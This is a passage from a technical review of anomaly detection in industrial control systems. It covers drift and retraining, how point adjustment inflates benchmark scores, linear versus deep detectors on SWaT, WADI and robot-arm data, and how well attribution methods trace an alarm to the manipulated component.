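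*DAICS* gives two examples. A chemical sensor that stays between 153 and 236 millivolts in the normal recording ranges from 141 to 328 in the attack recording, even when no attack is under way. A backup pump that never runs in the normal recording sometimes runs in the attack recording, including during normal operation.

Damage from the attacks, rather than drift, may explain part of the difference. Turrin and colleagues found that the plant stays unstable for a long time after an attack, while the labels return to "normal" as soon as the attack stops. Some of a detector's false alarms on SWaT may therefore be reasonable, because the plant has not yet recovered.

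The plant also changed over the years. Compared with the normal recording from 2015, two of the 25 sensors passed the test in 2017 and none in 2020. Almost no actuator combinations match between 2015 and the later years, but the operators had introduced a new code for the actuators' states, so the mismatch is weak evidence that the plant behaved differently.

Because of this shift, more readings from the 2015 normal recording would not necessarily help. A threshold set on the last few hours of that recording also has no guarantee on the attack recording, because the two sets of scores are not exchangeable. Kravchik and Shabtai remove unstable variables before training. When there is only one recording, they suggest finding these variables by comparing its first half with its second. Removing them reduces false alarms, but the detector no longer monitors them directly, so it may miss an attack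 on one of them.

### Retraining can absorb a slow fault

The obvious way to handle drift is to retrain the model. Moriano and colleagues distinguish between training a new model on all the data and updating the existing one with only the latest readings. An engineer can do either on a fixed schedule or when there are signs that the plant has changed. A schedule is simple, but the model may stop recognizing routines that haven't happened lately. Waiting for signs of change requires a way to tell harmless changes from faults, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve.

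Suppose a level sensor wears out and reads half a millimetre higher each day, and the alarm threshold is 20 mm. A model that never changes will raise an alarm after 40 days. Now suppose that the engineer retrains every day on the last 30 days, and that the model expects the average error of that period. This average is about 15 days old, so the residual is

0.5 mm × 30 / 2 = 7.5 mm

and it stays there. After a year the sensor is more than 180 mm off and the detector has never raised an alarm. In general, if the error grows by *v* a day and the retraining window covers *W* days, the residual levels off at *vW*/2, and any fault slower than 2 × threshold / *W* goes unnoticed. A longer window would catch slower faults but adapt more slowly to legitimate change. Keeping the original model running alongside the updated one is a cheap safeguard, since a growing gap between their predictions shows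 that something has changed, though not whether it is a fault.

Park and colleagues try to prevent a network from learning anomalies while it adapts. Their detector matches each short stretch of readings to the nearest of a fixed set of stored patterns (256 for SWaT). Some of these patterns match nothing in the training data. During operation, the detector scores a batch of readings, then treats the stretches that match a pattern used in training as normal and learns to reconstruct only those.

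Adaptation improved all nine of their measures on SWaT, but only slightly. F1 rose from 0.751 to 0.752, and VUS-PR from 0.655 to 0.665. They used only one random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. The safeguard should keep out sudden, strange readings. A slow fault could still get through, because its readings may stay closest to a familiar pattern as that pattern gradually shifts towards them.

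### Adapting with the help of a technician

The detector in *DAICS* relies on a person to decide what is normal. For the actuators, it stores the 146 combinations of settings found in SWaT's normal recording and raises an alarm at any other. For the sensors, a neural network uses 60 seconds of readings to predict values 50 seconds later. The gap is meant to stop the network from merely repeating the last values it received. An alarm goes off when the prediction error for a group of sensors stays above its threshold for 30 seconds.

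When a technician marks an alarm as false, the detector adds a new actuator combination to its list or retrains the last layers of the network for the affected sensors on a batch of 32 samples. This takes about 0.4 seconds. So few samples are enough because the rest of the network stays unchanged. The initial training still used most of SWaT's normal recording.

A second, smaller network adjusts the threshold by forecasting the prediction error from recent errors:

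threshold = base + highest forecast error

The threshold's base is the mean plus one standard deviation of the errors on held-back normal data. If the sensors become noisier, the errors grow and the threshold rises with them. The errors from a sudden attack can still exceed the threshold, because the forecast uses errors from before the attack. But no technician approves these changes, so a fault that increases the errors slowly enough could raise the threshold too and go undetected.

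| | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, F1 | 0.777 | 0.889 |
| SWaT, false alarms | 1,251 | 645 |
| WADI, F1 | 0.562 | 0.804 |
| WADI, false alarms | 684 | 226 |

These large gains suggest that much of the trouble on both datasets comes from normal behaviour missing from the training data. But they depend on a technician recognising every false alarm, and in the experiment the datasets' labels presumably stood in for the technician. The settings were also the ones that gave the best F1 on these two datasets, so the gains at a new plant will probably be somewhat smaller.

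The remaining false alarms on SWaT would still require 6.6 interventions an hour. If the detector reports only alarms that last at least five seconds, the rate drops to about two an hour, and the detector still finds 33 of the 36 attacks. With a 20-second minimum, the rate drops to just under one an hour, but the detector finds only 28 attacks.

Each intervention can also contaminate the model. If the technician dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, the detector immediately trains on it and becomes less likely to raise an alarm the next time. The technician therefore needs to know what set off the alarm before dismissing it.

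## What deep networks gain over simpler models, and what they cost to run

A deep network is worth the work of collecting more data, retraining and checking alarms only if it detects noticeably more anomalies than a simpler model would. Many papers report that it does, but much of the evidence depends on a scoring rule that can make almost any detector look excellent.

### Point adjustment

Under this rule, called point adjustment, a detector that flags at least one reading during an attack gets credit for every reading in that attack. False alarms still count one by one. The reasoning is that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating, so penalising a detector for not flagging the rest seems unfair. But the credit for a single lucky alarm grows with the length of the attack.

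Suppose a recording of a million readings contains 100 attacks, each 1,000 readings long, and a useless detector flags 1% of readings at random. It will flag about ten readings in each attack. The chance that it flags none in a given attack is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so it almost certainly gets full credit for all 100.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked readings counted as detected | 1,000 | 100,000 |
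| False alarms | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

SWaT is especially vulnerable to this effect. Boggia and colleagues count 35 attacked stretches in its test data, averaging 1,560 readings each. The longest has 35,900 readings, about two thirds of all the attacked readings. A detector that raised only one alarm in five days, somewhere in that stretch, would miss the other 34 attacks and still get an adjusted F1 of 0.79.

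Researchers have proposed stricter scoring rules. Event-level F1 counts each attack once, however long it lasts. Under a delay limit, an alarm counts only if it comes within the first few readings of the attack.

### The criticisms of 2021 to 2024

In a 2021 paper, Wu and Keogh argued that the usual benchmarks were creating an "illusion of progress". As Boggia and colleagues summarise the paper, most of the popular test series contained anomalies so obvious that a simple rule or one line of code could find them. Wu and Keogh offered a new collection with less obvious anomalies, but each series has only one variable, so the collection can't be used to test whether a detector has learned how sensors relate to each other.

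Researchers had reported detection rates above 99% for some classifiers trained on labelled attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, pointed out that researchers usually tested such classifiers on the same types of attack used in training. For some types, detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% when Kus and colleagues left that type out of training. This result doesn't apply to detectors trained only on normal data, but it means the two groups' scores shouldn't be compared directly.

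In 2024 Liu and Paparrizos published TSB-AD, a curated collection of more than 1,000 time series. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* that the study found old statistical methods such as PCA surprisingly strong, but found that deep networks still did better on recordings with many variables.

### Linear and deep detectors on the same recordings

Boggia and colleagues' June 2025 benchmark covers ten datasets and five deep detectors. For comparison, it includes a trivial method that uses the absolute size of the readings as the anomaly score. It again uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which guessing scores 0.

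| Data | Absolute size of readings | Best deep detector | Weakest deep detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet company's servers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| SWaT, one variable | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SWaT | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| WADI water network | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

A deep network does only slightly better than a method with no training on the first two datasets, but much better on the two full water datasets, although one of the five networks also scored zero on SWaT. The study doesn't show that the task needs a deep network, because it includes no linear or distance-based detector. Boggia and colleagues also don't say whether they used point adjustment. Their 0.96 on SWaT is well above the F1 of 0.88 that Ozbek and colleagues got from their best detector with clean training data, so it is safest to compare scores only within each study.

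Yugay and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in February 2026. Their detector predicts each reading as a weighted sum of the previous *p* readings of all the variables:

*x̂*(*t*) = *b* + *W*₁ *x*(*t*−1) + … + *W*ₚ *x*(*t*−*p*)

The anomaly score is the squared residual. Ordinary least squares uses a single matrix formula to find the weights that minimise the error on the training data, so training needs no random starting point or repeated passes through the recording. A second version, reduced-rank regression, restricts the predictions to combinations of a small number of patterns, much as PCA does.

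The table gives some of their results on SWaT. For every detector they used the threshold that gave the best score, which requires labels.

| Detector | Kind | Adjusted F1 | Adjusted F1, alarm within five readings | Event-level F1, alarm within five readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-rank regression | Linear | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary least squares | Linear | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| KAN-AD | Neural | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.005 |
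| CATCH | Neural | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| OFA | Neural | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.007 |
| TimesNet | Neural | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.005 |

The linear models did better than the neural ones on all three measures. A more striking difference is that detectors that look nearly perfect with point adjustment look almost useless when each attack counts once and the alarm has to come within five seconds. Five seconds is a harsh limit for a water plant, where a tank takes minutes to overflow, so the last column understates how useful these detectors could be. The middle column probably overstates it, since promptly detecting the longest attack alone would give a score of about 0.79.

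Neural detectors still beat linear models on some data. On data from a NASA satellite, the best neural detector had an adjusted F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the linear ones. Yugay and colleagues also sorted anomalies in single-variable series by type. Least squares was best at detecting isolated odd readings. KAN-AD was better at detecting changes in trend and clearly better at detecting patterns with the wrong shape, where its event-level score was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for least squares.

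The comparison somewhat favours the linear models because Yugay and colleagues tuned those models' window length, rank and preprocessing for each dataset, but ran the neural detectors with the settings recommended in the original papers. For SWaT, they chose a window of 256 readings and used the changes between readings instead of the readings themselves. Still, the result shows that a carefully tuned linear model can match or beat the published neural detectors on the field's most used plant data, which undermines the assumption that deep networks are clearly more accurate there.

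"Linear" doesn't necessarily mean small, though. With 51 variables and a window of 256, ordinary least squares has

51 × (51 × 256 + 1) = 665,907 weights

which is about twice as many as the LSTM layer with 256 units described earlier. Its advantage is that the best weights can be calculated directly. When other researchers' versions of the linear model were trained by gradual adjustment, as a neural network is, they did worse. On one set of artificial series, the adjusted F1 was 0.73 for such a version and 0.91 for least squares.

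Yugay and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the linear model works. If the readings follow a stationary Gaussian process, meaning that any set of them has a joint normal distribution that depends only on how far apart in time they are, then the best prediction from a window is a weighted sum of its readings. The squared residual then measures how improbable the new reading is. A plant that switches between filtering and backwash doesn't fit this description well, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a linear model will work there.

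### How the choice of rival and measure changes the answer

A new network can look much better than older methods because the older methods did badly in that test. *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection via Dual-Branch Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.47 on SWaT for both the isolation forest and the one-class SVM. Ozbek and colleagues got 0.73 and 0.81 from the same two methods on SWaT. They set their thresholds using labelled data, and their random data split made the task easier, which probably explains much of the difference. In their study, the best neural detector scored only 0.005 higher than the best simple one.

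Whether a deep network beats a simpler model also depends on the measure. *VAN-AD* (2026) uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. On counts of people entering and leaving a building, PCA and the paper's own deep network had almost the same AUROC, 0.790 and 0.797. On VUS-PR, which depends much more on false alarms when anomalies are rare, PCA scored only 0.10 and the deep network 0.41. On network traffic data, a clustering method had the best AUROC of all, but its VUS-PR was far below the deep network's, and both VUS-PR scores were close to zero. VUS-PR is more relevant to an operator who has to deal with false alarms.

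Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval Over Training* that recent benchmarks consistently show no single detector is best on every kind of data. Their method looks up similar recordings in a library and uses the detectors that worked best on those. This avoids running every candidate detector on the new data, but the library needs labelled anomalies, and the method so far handles only one variable at a time.

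### A robot arm that moves cans

The strongest evidence for deep networks comes from a robot arm. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications* (Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings of a six-joint arm that uses a vacuum gripper to move a can from a conveyor belt to a fixed spot. The can starts at a random position, so normal runs differ. Each run lasts about 11 seconds and produces 130 signals, including commanded and measured positions, torques, currents and voltages.

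Brockmann and colleagues recorded 948 normal runs for training. They then alternated between normal runs and staged faults to get a test set of 419 normal and 755 faulty runs. The 12 types of fault include extra friction in a joint, a dropped can, a can of the wrong weight and a collision with a hanging cable. They chose subtle faults because the robot's built-in safety system already stops it after a large deviation.

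The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so guessing would get 50. The averages cover all 12 types of fault.

| Detector | Average | Gripper fails to pick up the can | Arm drops the can | Arm hits a cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVT-Flow (normalizing flow) | 93.6 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 84.7 |
| Hidden Markov model | 87.4 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| LSTM variational autoencoder | 86.7 | 100.0 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
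| Convolutional autoencoder | 85.2 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| PCA | 80.0 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 75.7 |
| GANF (graph network with a flow) | 79.9 | 47.6 | 72.1 | 82.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 77.5 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 74.5 |

MVT-Flow, which Brockmann and colleagues designed for this data, did much better than PCA and the nearest-neighbour method. Depth alone didn't produce the gain, since the hidden Markov model, which is not a neural network, beat the three other deep detectors on average. That model assumes the arm moves between a few hidden states (seven here), each with its own typical readings. One of the deep detectors, GANF, did no better than PCA, possibly because it ran with settings its developers had chosen for SWaT.

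Brockmann and colleagues also trained MVT-Flow on random subsets of the runs, the smallest an eighth of the total, and concluded that detection quality was high only with many examples. This supports the complaint that deep detectors need a lot of data, but the full training set covers less than three hours of the arm's work, which a factory could record in one shift.

*FactoryNet* (2026), which combines several sets of robot recordings, tests a much simpler network on the same data. The network has three hidden layers and about 175,000 weights, and it receives no past readings. It predicts how the joints should behave at each moment from 18 commanded positions, speeds and accelerations. The results depended heavily on which signals it predicted.

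| Inputs | Predicted signals | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 commanded-motion signals | Torque measured by sensors | 94.8 |
| 18 commanded-motion signals | Motor torque estimated by the robot | 82.8 |
| All 124 other signals | Motor torque estimated by the robot | 76.2 |
| 18 commanded-motion signals | Joint positions and speeds | 61.3 |

The best version slightly outperformed MVT-Flow. The poor result for positions and speeds makes sense because the controller compensates for faults such as extra joint friction by increasing the motor's effort, which keeps the arm's position almost normal but changes the torque. Giving the network every available signal probably hurt detection because some of those signals also reflect the fault, so the network can predict the abnormal torque accurately, leaving only a small residual.

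The score of 94.8 is the best of nine combinations that the researchers compared on labelled faults, so a small part of it may be luck. But the gap between 61 and 95 is far larger than the gaps between most of the detectors in the previous table. Knowing which relation a fault would disturb improved detection more than using a more elaborate network did.

These scores measure how well the detectors judge finished runs, which is easier than raising an alarm during a run. To adapt MVT-Flow for early detection, *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (2024) had to add shortened runs to the training data, because the original flow would treat any unfinished run as unfamiliar. The *FactoryNet* network makes a separate prediction at each moment, so it would be easier to use online, although its published scores are averages over whole runs.

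### When a deep network should have the advantage

A linear model describes a robot arm badly. The torque needed to hold an arm segment against gravity follows a cosine curve, from its maximum when the segment is horizontal to zero when it is vertical. Water plants also have nonlinear relations. The flow through a valve depends on how far it is open multiplied by a pressure term, and a linear model can't represent this product because it only computes weighted sums. A linear model can still be accurate if the plant stays close to one operating point, which may be one reason such models do well on SWaT's repetitive cycles.

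Large numbers of variables can also favour a neural network. With Pepper's 256 variables and a window of 60 readings, ordinary least squares needs

256 × 60 = 15,360 weights

for each variable it predicts, not counting the constant. The robot's training set has only 14,000 time points, so the model has more unknowns than examples and can fit the training data perfectly without learning anything reliable. An LSTM with 256 units has about 525,000 weights in total, compared with 3.9 million for the linear model. Reduced-rank regression or a penalty on large weights would ease the problem, so this is an argument against the plainest linear model more than against linear models in general.

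Linear models also have difficulty with changing modes, because any linear model that preserves every mode must also preserve mixtures of them, as Yamaç and colleagues proved. An engineer who knows the modes could fit a separate linear model to each, but each model would have less data, and transitions between modes would need their own treatment. A neural network can learn the modes and the transitions together.

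These advantages may not show up in tests on SWaT, the usual plant dataset. A model of the whole system should help most to find anomalies in which only the relation between variables is wrong, and SWaT has few if any of these. The published comparisons therefore show that deep networks are often unnecessary on the available test data, but they don't establish that deep networks are unnecessary in plants.

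### Training, tuning, retraining and live decisions

The complaint about heavy computing combines several costs that affect a plant differently.

Training a moderately sized network takes little compute. Ozbek and colleagues trained their LSTM autoencoder in 140 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for PCA. Some designs need much more. Boggia and colleagues had to cut the SWaT dataset to a tenth of its size because all but one of their models struggled with the full recording. They also limited one network, TranAD, to the first 30 variables of each dataset.

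Searching for good settings multiplies training time. Ozbek and colleagues tried 216 configurations of the LSTM autoencoder. At 140 seconds each, that takes about eight and a half hours, or a full day with three random seeds. Boggia and colleagues tried 12 configurations of one network with five seeds each, or 60 training runs per dataset. A plant can run a search for a few days, but it usually has no labelled attacks with which to compare the configurations. Boggia and colleagues even based their window lengths on how long the anomalies in the test data lasted. Linear models have fewer settings, but Yugay and colleagues still had to choose a window and a rank.

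Retraining usually doesn't require repeating the search. Even a daily run of 140 seconds would occupy a computer for less than 0.2% of the time. The staff time needed to check the new data and reset the threshold costs more than the computing.

Detectors in a water plant are rarely too slow for live use, because readings arrive a second apart. On the robot data, Brockmann and colleagues measured how long each detector took to score a complete run recorded at 100 readings a second. MVT-Flow took 13.1 milliseconds and the convolutional autoencoder took 0.43 milliseconds, both on a powerful graphics card. PCA took 4.7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The two slowest methods, the hidden Markov model at 75.9 milliseconds and the nearest-neighbour search at 102.1 milliseconds, are not neural networks. A nearest-neighbour detector slows down as its training set grows because it compares each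 new run with the stored ones, while a trained network's scoring time does not depend on how much data it learned from.

A robot leaves less time for each calculation. MVT-Flow takes 13.1 milliseconds to score a whole run. If it had to do this after every reading, at 100 readings a second, it would have only 10 milliseconds each time, so it would need a faster implementation or less frequent checks. At one reading a second, scoring would use about 1.3% of the available time.

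Most plants are short of labelled faults and of time from people who know the system. Processing power becomes a limit mainly when the detector has to run on the small computers that control the machinery, and the survey's warning about dedicated hardware concerns this case.

### Running a detector on a plant controller

In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neural detector can run on such a device. They reduced SWaT's 51 variables to 10 by removing those that largely duplicated others and then keeping the most informative of the rest. They trained a small LSTM with 16 units on a gaming laptop, feeding it the data in blocks of 1,000 readings to limit memory use. Then they ran the trained network on an industrial controller with 4 GB of memory.

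The program used about 709 MB on the controller, which is less than a fifth of its memory. Hardly any of that can be the network itself. By the usual formula, the LSTM has

4 × 16 × (10 + 16 + 1) = 1,728 weights

which take up about 7 kilobytes. Most of the memory must go to the general-purpose software that runs the network and to the data, so a leaner program might fit on a much smaller controller. Many industrial controllers have far less than 4 GB, and Joshi and colleagues did not measure power use or whether the detector always responds within a fixed time. A controller needs that guarantee if the detector shares a processor with the program that opens the valves.

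Joshi and colleagues trained their small network on labels that they generated with three rules, so it is not unsupervised in the sense used here. One rule marks a reading as anomalous if a valve is open but the flow is near zero. The reported F1 of about 0.98 on SWaT therefore measures how well the network reproduces the rules, and doesn't show that such a small network can detect attacks. The controller could apply the rules directly with far less computing. On WADI, the rules marked 60% of the readings as anomalous, whereas attacks make up under 6% of that system's usual test data. The network's F1 there was 0.96, but a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.75.

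The experiment shows that a small network trained elsewhere can run on a controller with 4 GB of memory, but it is weaker evidence about how well the network detects anomalies. Many plants don't need to run the detector on a controller. SWaT, for instance, already sends every reading to a server, where a larger detector could run without using the controllers' memory or processing time.

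## Whether an alarm can be traced to the component at fault

Someone who has to act on a detector's alarm may want to know which variables raised the anomaly score, which component is faulty or manipulated, what caused the problem, or what to do about it. People call an answer to any of these questions an explanation, but the answers can all be different.

### A false level and a healthy flow sensor

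Suppose a controller opens a water tank's inlet valve when the reported level falls to 500 mm and closes it at 800 mm. A flow sensor on the inlet pipe reads 40 litres a minute when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut. Readings arrive every ten seconds, and the level falls 5 mm between readings while the valve is shut. When the level is 540 mm, an attacker starts subtracting 35 mm from the level sensor's signal. The next true level is 535 mm, but the controller receives 500 mm and opens the valve.

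The table compares the values the nominal model predicted with those the detector received. The scaled residual is the residual divided by the typical error for that variable, and the score is the sum of the squared scaled residuals.

| Variable | Expected | Measured | Typical error | Scaled residual | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet flow (litres a minute) | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 78% |
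| Inlet valve (0 = shut, 1 = open) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 20% |
| Level (mm) | 535 | 500 | 5 | −7 | 2% |

The detector catches the attack but attributes the alarm mostly to the flow sensor, which is correctly measuring an inflow of 40 litres a minute. The valve also followed the controller's command. The detector ranks the manipulated level sensor last.

| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
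| Which variables raised the score? | Mostly the inlet flow, then the valve |
| Which component is faulty or manipulated? | The level sensor |
| What caused the trouble? | An attacker shifted the signal, though a badly calibrated sensor could give the same readings |
| What should the operator do? | Measure the level another way and work the valve by hand until the sensor is trustworthy |

Attribution methods address only the question about the score. Researchers usually judge them by how high they rank the manipulated component, because operators want to find that component. Answering the other two questions requires information from outside the recordings, such as access logs and the plant's procedures.

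A similar delay between the manipulation and the alarm occurred in SWaT. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control systems), describe an attack that raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT-504, to 16. The sensor's own residual was too small to trigger an alarm. Their network raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and their residuals had grown.

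### How attribution methods assign blame

The simplest method ranks the variables by their squared residuals, as in the first table, and takes no extra computing.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the *N* variables and the winnings are the anomaly score. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the variables in the set *S* keep their actual readings and the others get replacement values from normal data. The contribution of variable *i* is

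*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of variables that excludes *i*. The second bracket is the rise in the score from restoring *i*'s actual reading. The first bracket weights each set so that *φ*ᵢ is the average rise over all the orders in which the variables' readings could be restored.

In the earlier example of two flow meters on one pipe, readings of 56 and 44 gave a score of 144 when the score used the covariance. Replacing one reading with its meter's average of 50 lowers the score to 36, and replacing both lowers it to 0. Restoring the first meter's reading adds 36 if the second is at 50 and 108 if the second is at 44, an average of 72. The second meter also contributes 72, and the two contributions add up to the full score.

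With 44 variables, an exact calculation would need about 8.8 trillion sets for each variable, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the window, runs the detector on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficients show how strongly each variable affects the output near the current readings. LEMNA is similar but fits a mixture of linear formulas, which can approximate more complicated detector behavior.

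Gradient methods look inside the network. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one input changed slightly. A saliency map, in the version that Fung and colleagues use, multiplies each input by its gradient. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient over *n* steps on a straight line from a baseline *b* to the actual input *x*:

*IG*ⱼ = ( *x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ ) × (1/*n*) Σₖ ∂*s*/∂*x*ⱼ, evaluated at *b* + (*k*/*n*)( *x* − *b* )

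With enough steps, these contributions add up to the difference between the score at *x* and the score at *b*. With a baseline of 50 for both flow meters, each meter's contribution is again 72.

### What the baseline does

A reading's contribution to the anomaly score is measured against a baseline, and an unsuitable baseline can make the result meaningless. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe both read 56 at a busy but normal moment, which gives a score of 1.5. Replacing one reading with that meter's average of 50 raises the score to 36, because the two meters should never differ that much. The actual reading therefore appears to lower the score by about 35, but this figure mostly reflects an impossible combination of readings that the method created. Averages are also a poor baseline for a plant that alternates between filtering and backwash, because the plant may never be in a state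 between the two.

A conditional baseline avoids this by replacing a reading with a value that normally accompanies the other readings. If the first meter reads 56, the second normally reads about 55.9. When the readings are 56 and 44, replacing the 44 with 55.9 cuts the score from 144 to 1.4. Replacing the 56 with the value that normally accompanies 44 cuts the score by the same amount, so the two meters look equally responsible. No attribution method can identify the faulty meter from these two readings alone. A reading from a third meter on the pipe could show which one is wrong.

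### A test on 156 manipulations

Early results for residual ranking were encouraging but came from very few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai traced eight of ten SWaT attacks to the right place by checking the one to four largest residuals. Hwang and Lee reported success on another system after testing two attacks.

Fung and colleagues tested the idea on many more, using five detectors trained on normal data. Two were statistical methods that treat each variable separately: a linear autoregressive model and PASAD, which measures how far a signal has moved from its usual pattern. The other three were neural networks that predict the next reading from the previous 50: a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM).

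The test data included 47 real attacks on SWaT and the WADI water network. The researchers counted each changed variable separately, which gave 67 manipulations because some attacks changed several variables at once. They created another 89 by altering one sensor or actuator at a time in a simulated chemical plant.

For each attack that a detector caught, they ranked the variables by residual at the moment of the first alarm. The table shows the average rank of the manipulated variable divided by the number of variables, so lower is better and guessing would give about 0.5.

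| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.38 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.19 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.17 |

Even with the best detector for this purpose, the variable with the largest residual was the wrong one about three times in five. With 51 variables, as in SWaT, an average rank of 0.14 is about seventh place. The rows are not strictly comparable because each detector caught different attacks. Still, the two statistical methods did much worse, probably because they look at each variable alone and can't allow for how one component responds to another.

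The researchers then tried eight attribution methods from other fields, first under ideal conditions. They took a normal window, treated the network's own prediction as the true next reading so that the error started at zero, and shifted one variable by two standard deviations. On SWaT with the convolutional network, saliency maps and SHAP gave the altered variable an average rank of 2.6, LEMNA 3.8 and residual ranking 16.4. Integrated gradients never did as well as the plain saliency map. Fung and colleagues suggest that this is because no single baseline represents a plant's normal behaviour.

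The advantage disappeared on the attacks themselves. At the moment of the alarm, saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA had average ranks between 0.19 and 0.26, and all three did worse than residual ranking on every network. Part of the reason may be that SHAP and LEMNA explain a single output, so the researchers applied them to whichever variable had the largest prediction error. In the tank example, this would show which inputs led the network to expect no inflow, not which component was false.

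### When the alarm comes too early or too late

Each network processed a window of 50 readings at a time, and the results depended heavily on how much of the attack was in that window. The table gives average ranks for the convolutional network.

| Readings from start of attack to alarm | Manipulations | Residuals | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
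| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

An early alarm helps limit damage, but it is hard to trace to the component at fault because most of the data window still comes from before the attack. LEMNA was not much better than guessing on these early alarms. Half of the convolutional network's alarms came this early, and only a tenth came in the middle period, when SHAP and the saliency map worked best.

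Late alarms are harder to interpret. When Fung and colleagues followed the same attacks over time, residual ranking was accurate at first and got worse as the effects spread. But its best result in the table was on the attacks with the latest alarms. Those attacks must differ from the others in some way that makes them easier to trace, so a late alarm doesn't by itself mean that the largest residual is at the wrong component.

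The researchers also ran the methods on a window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA's average rank improved from about 0.24 to between 0.08 and 0.11, while residual ranking stayed between 0.15 and 0.18. LEMNA did almost as well on attacks that the network never detected, with average ranks of 0.11 to 0.14, but residual ranking worsened to between 0.33 and 0.38.

When an alarm goes off during a real attack, nobody knows when the attack began. But an engineer investigating afterwards can try several starting points in the plant's stored readings. The better results are therefore more relevant to an investigation than to the first minutes after an alarm.

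### Valves, pumps and gradual changes

The average rank also depended on the kind of component. These are the averages for the convolutional network, again with the window starting at the beginning of the attack.

| Method | Sensors | Actuators with a continuous range | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| SHAP | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
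| LEMNA | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

No method dealt well with on/off pumps and valves. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat "on" and "off" as ordinary numbers, so they consider values in between that no pump can take. But the type of actuator may not be the only reason the methods did worse on these devices than on continuous actuators. More than half of the actuator manipulations came from the simulator, where only one variable changed at a time, while SWaT's pumps and valves are on/off devices and some of the real attacks hit several at once. LEMNA did better on attacks on one variable (average rank 0.07) than on attacks on several (0.25).

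Every method traced larger manipulations more easily, which somewhat limits the methods' practical value, because an operator may notice a large deviation without help.

Alarms were hardest to trace when a sensor's reading changed gradually. In the simulator, the researchers moved sensors to the same false value either at once or in a steady ramp, and compared five cases that all three networks detected. With the convolutional network, the ramp increased the average time to an alarm from 200 to 1,232 seconds. LEMNA's average rank, where lower is better, rose from 0.12 to 0.55, which is worse than guessing. Residual ranking worsened less, from 0.08 to 0.15. Five cases are few, but a wearing sensor also drifts gradually, so the result is a concern for maintenance as well as security.

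### Combining methods

Since each method fails in different situations, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. After putting the scores on a common scale, they add them up for each variable:

*s* = *s*(residual) + *β* × [ *s*(saliency) + *s*(LEMNA) ]

*β* is 1 for sensors and larger for actuators, because residual ranking is weak for actuators. Values between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best for the convolutional network on all three systems. The researchers recommend using 2.5 and waiting 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm before running the calculation.

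The combination ranked the manipulated variable higher on average than any single method did at most moments, including when the calculation started from the alarm. The improvement was measured on the same attacks that were used to tune *β*, so it may be slightly smaller at another plant.

### What seven operators made of imperfect lists

A list can be useful even if its first entry is wrong. To find out how accurate such a list has to be, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, in fields such as electricity transmission, manufacturing and unmanned vehicles. All had used rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine learning.

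The participants saw a sample alarm from SWaT with a ranked list of sensors and actuators. They rated how useful such lists with different lengths and error rates would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The error rate, in brackets below, is how often the list leaves out the manipulated component.

| Variables shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
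| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

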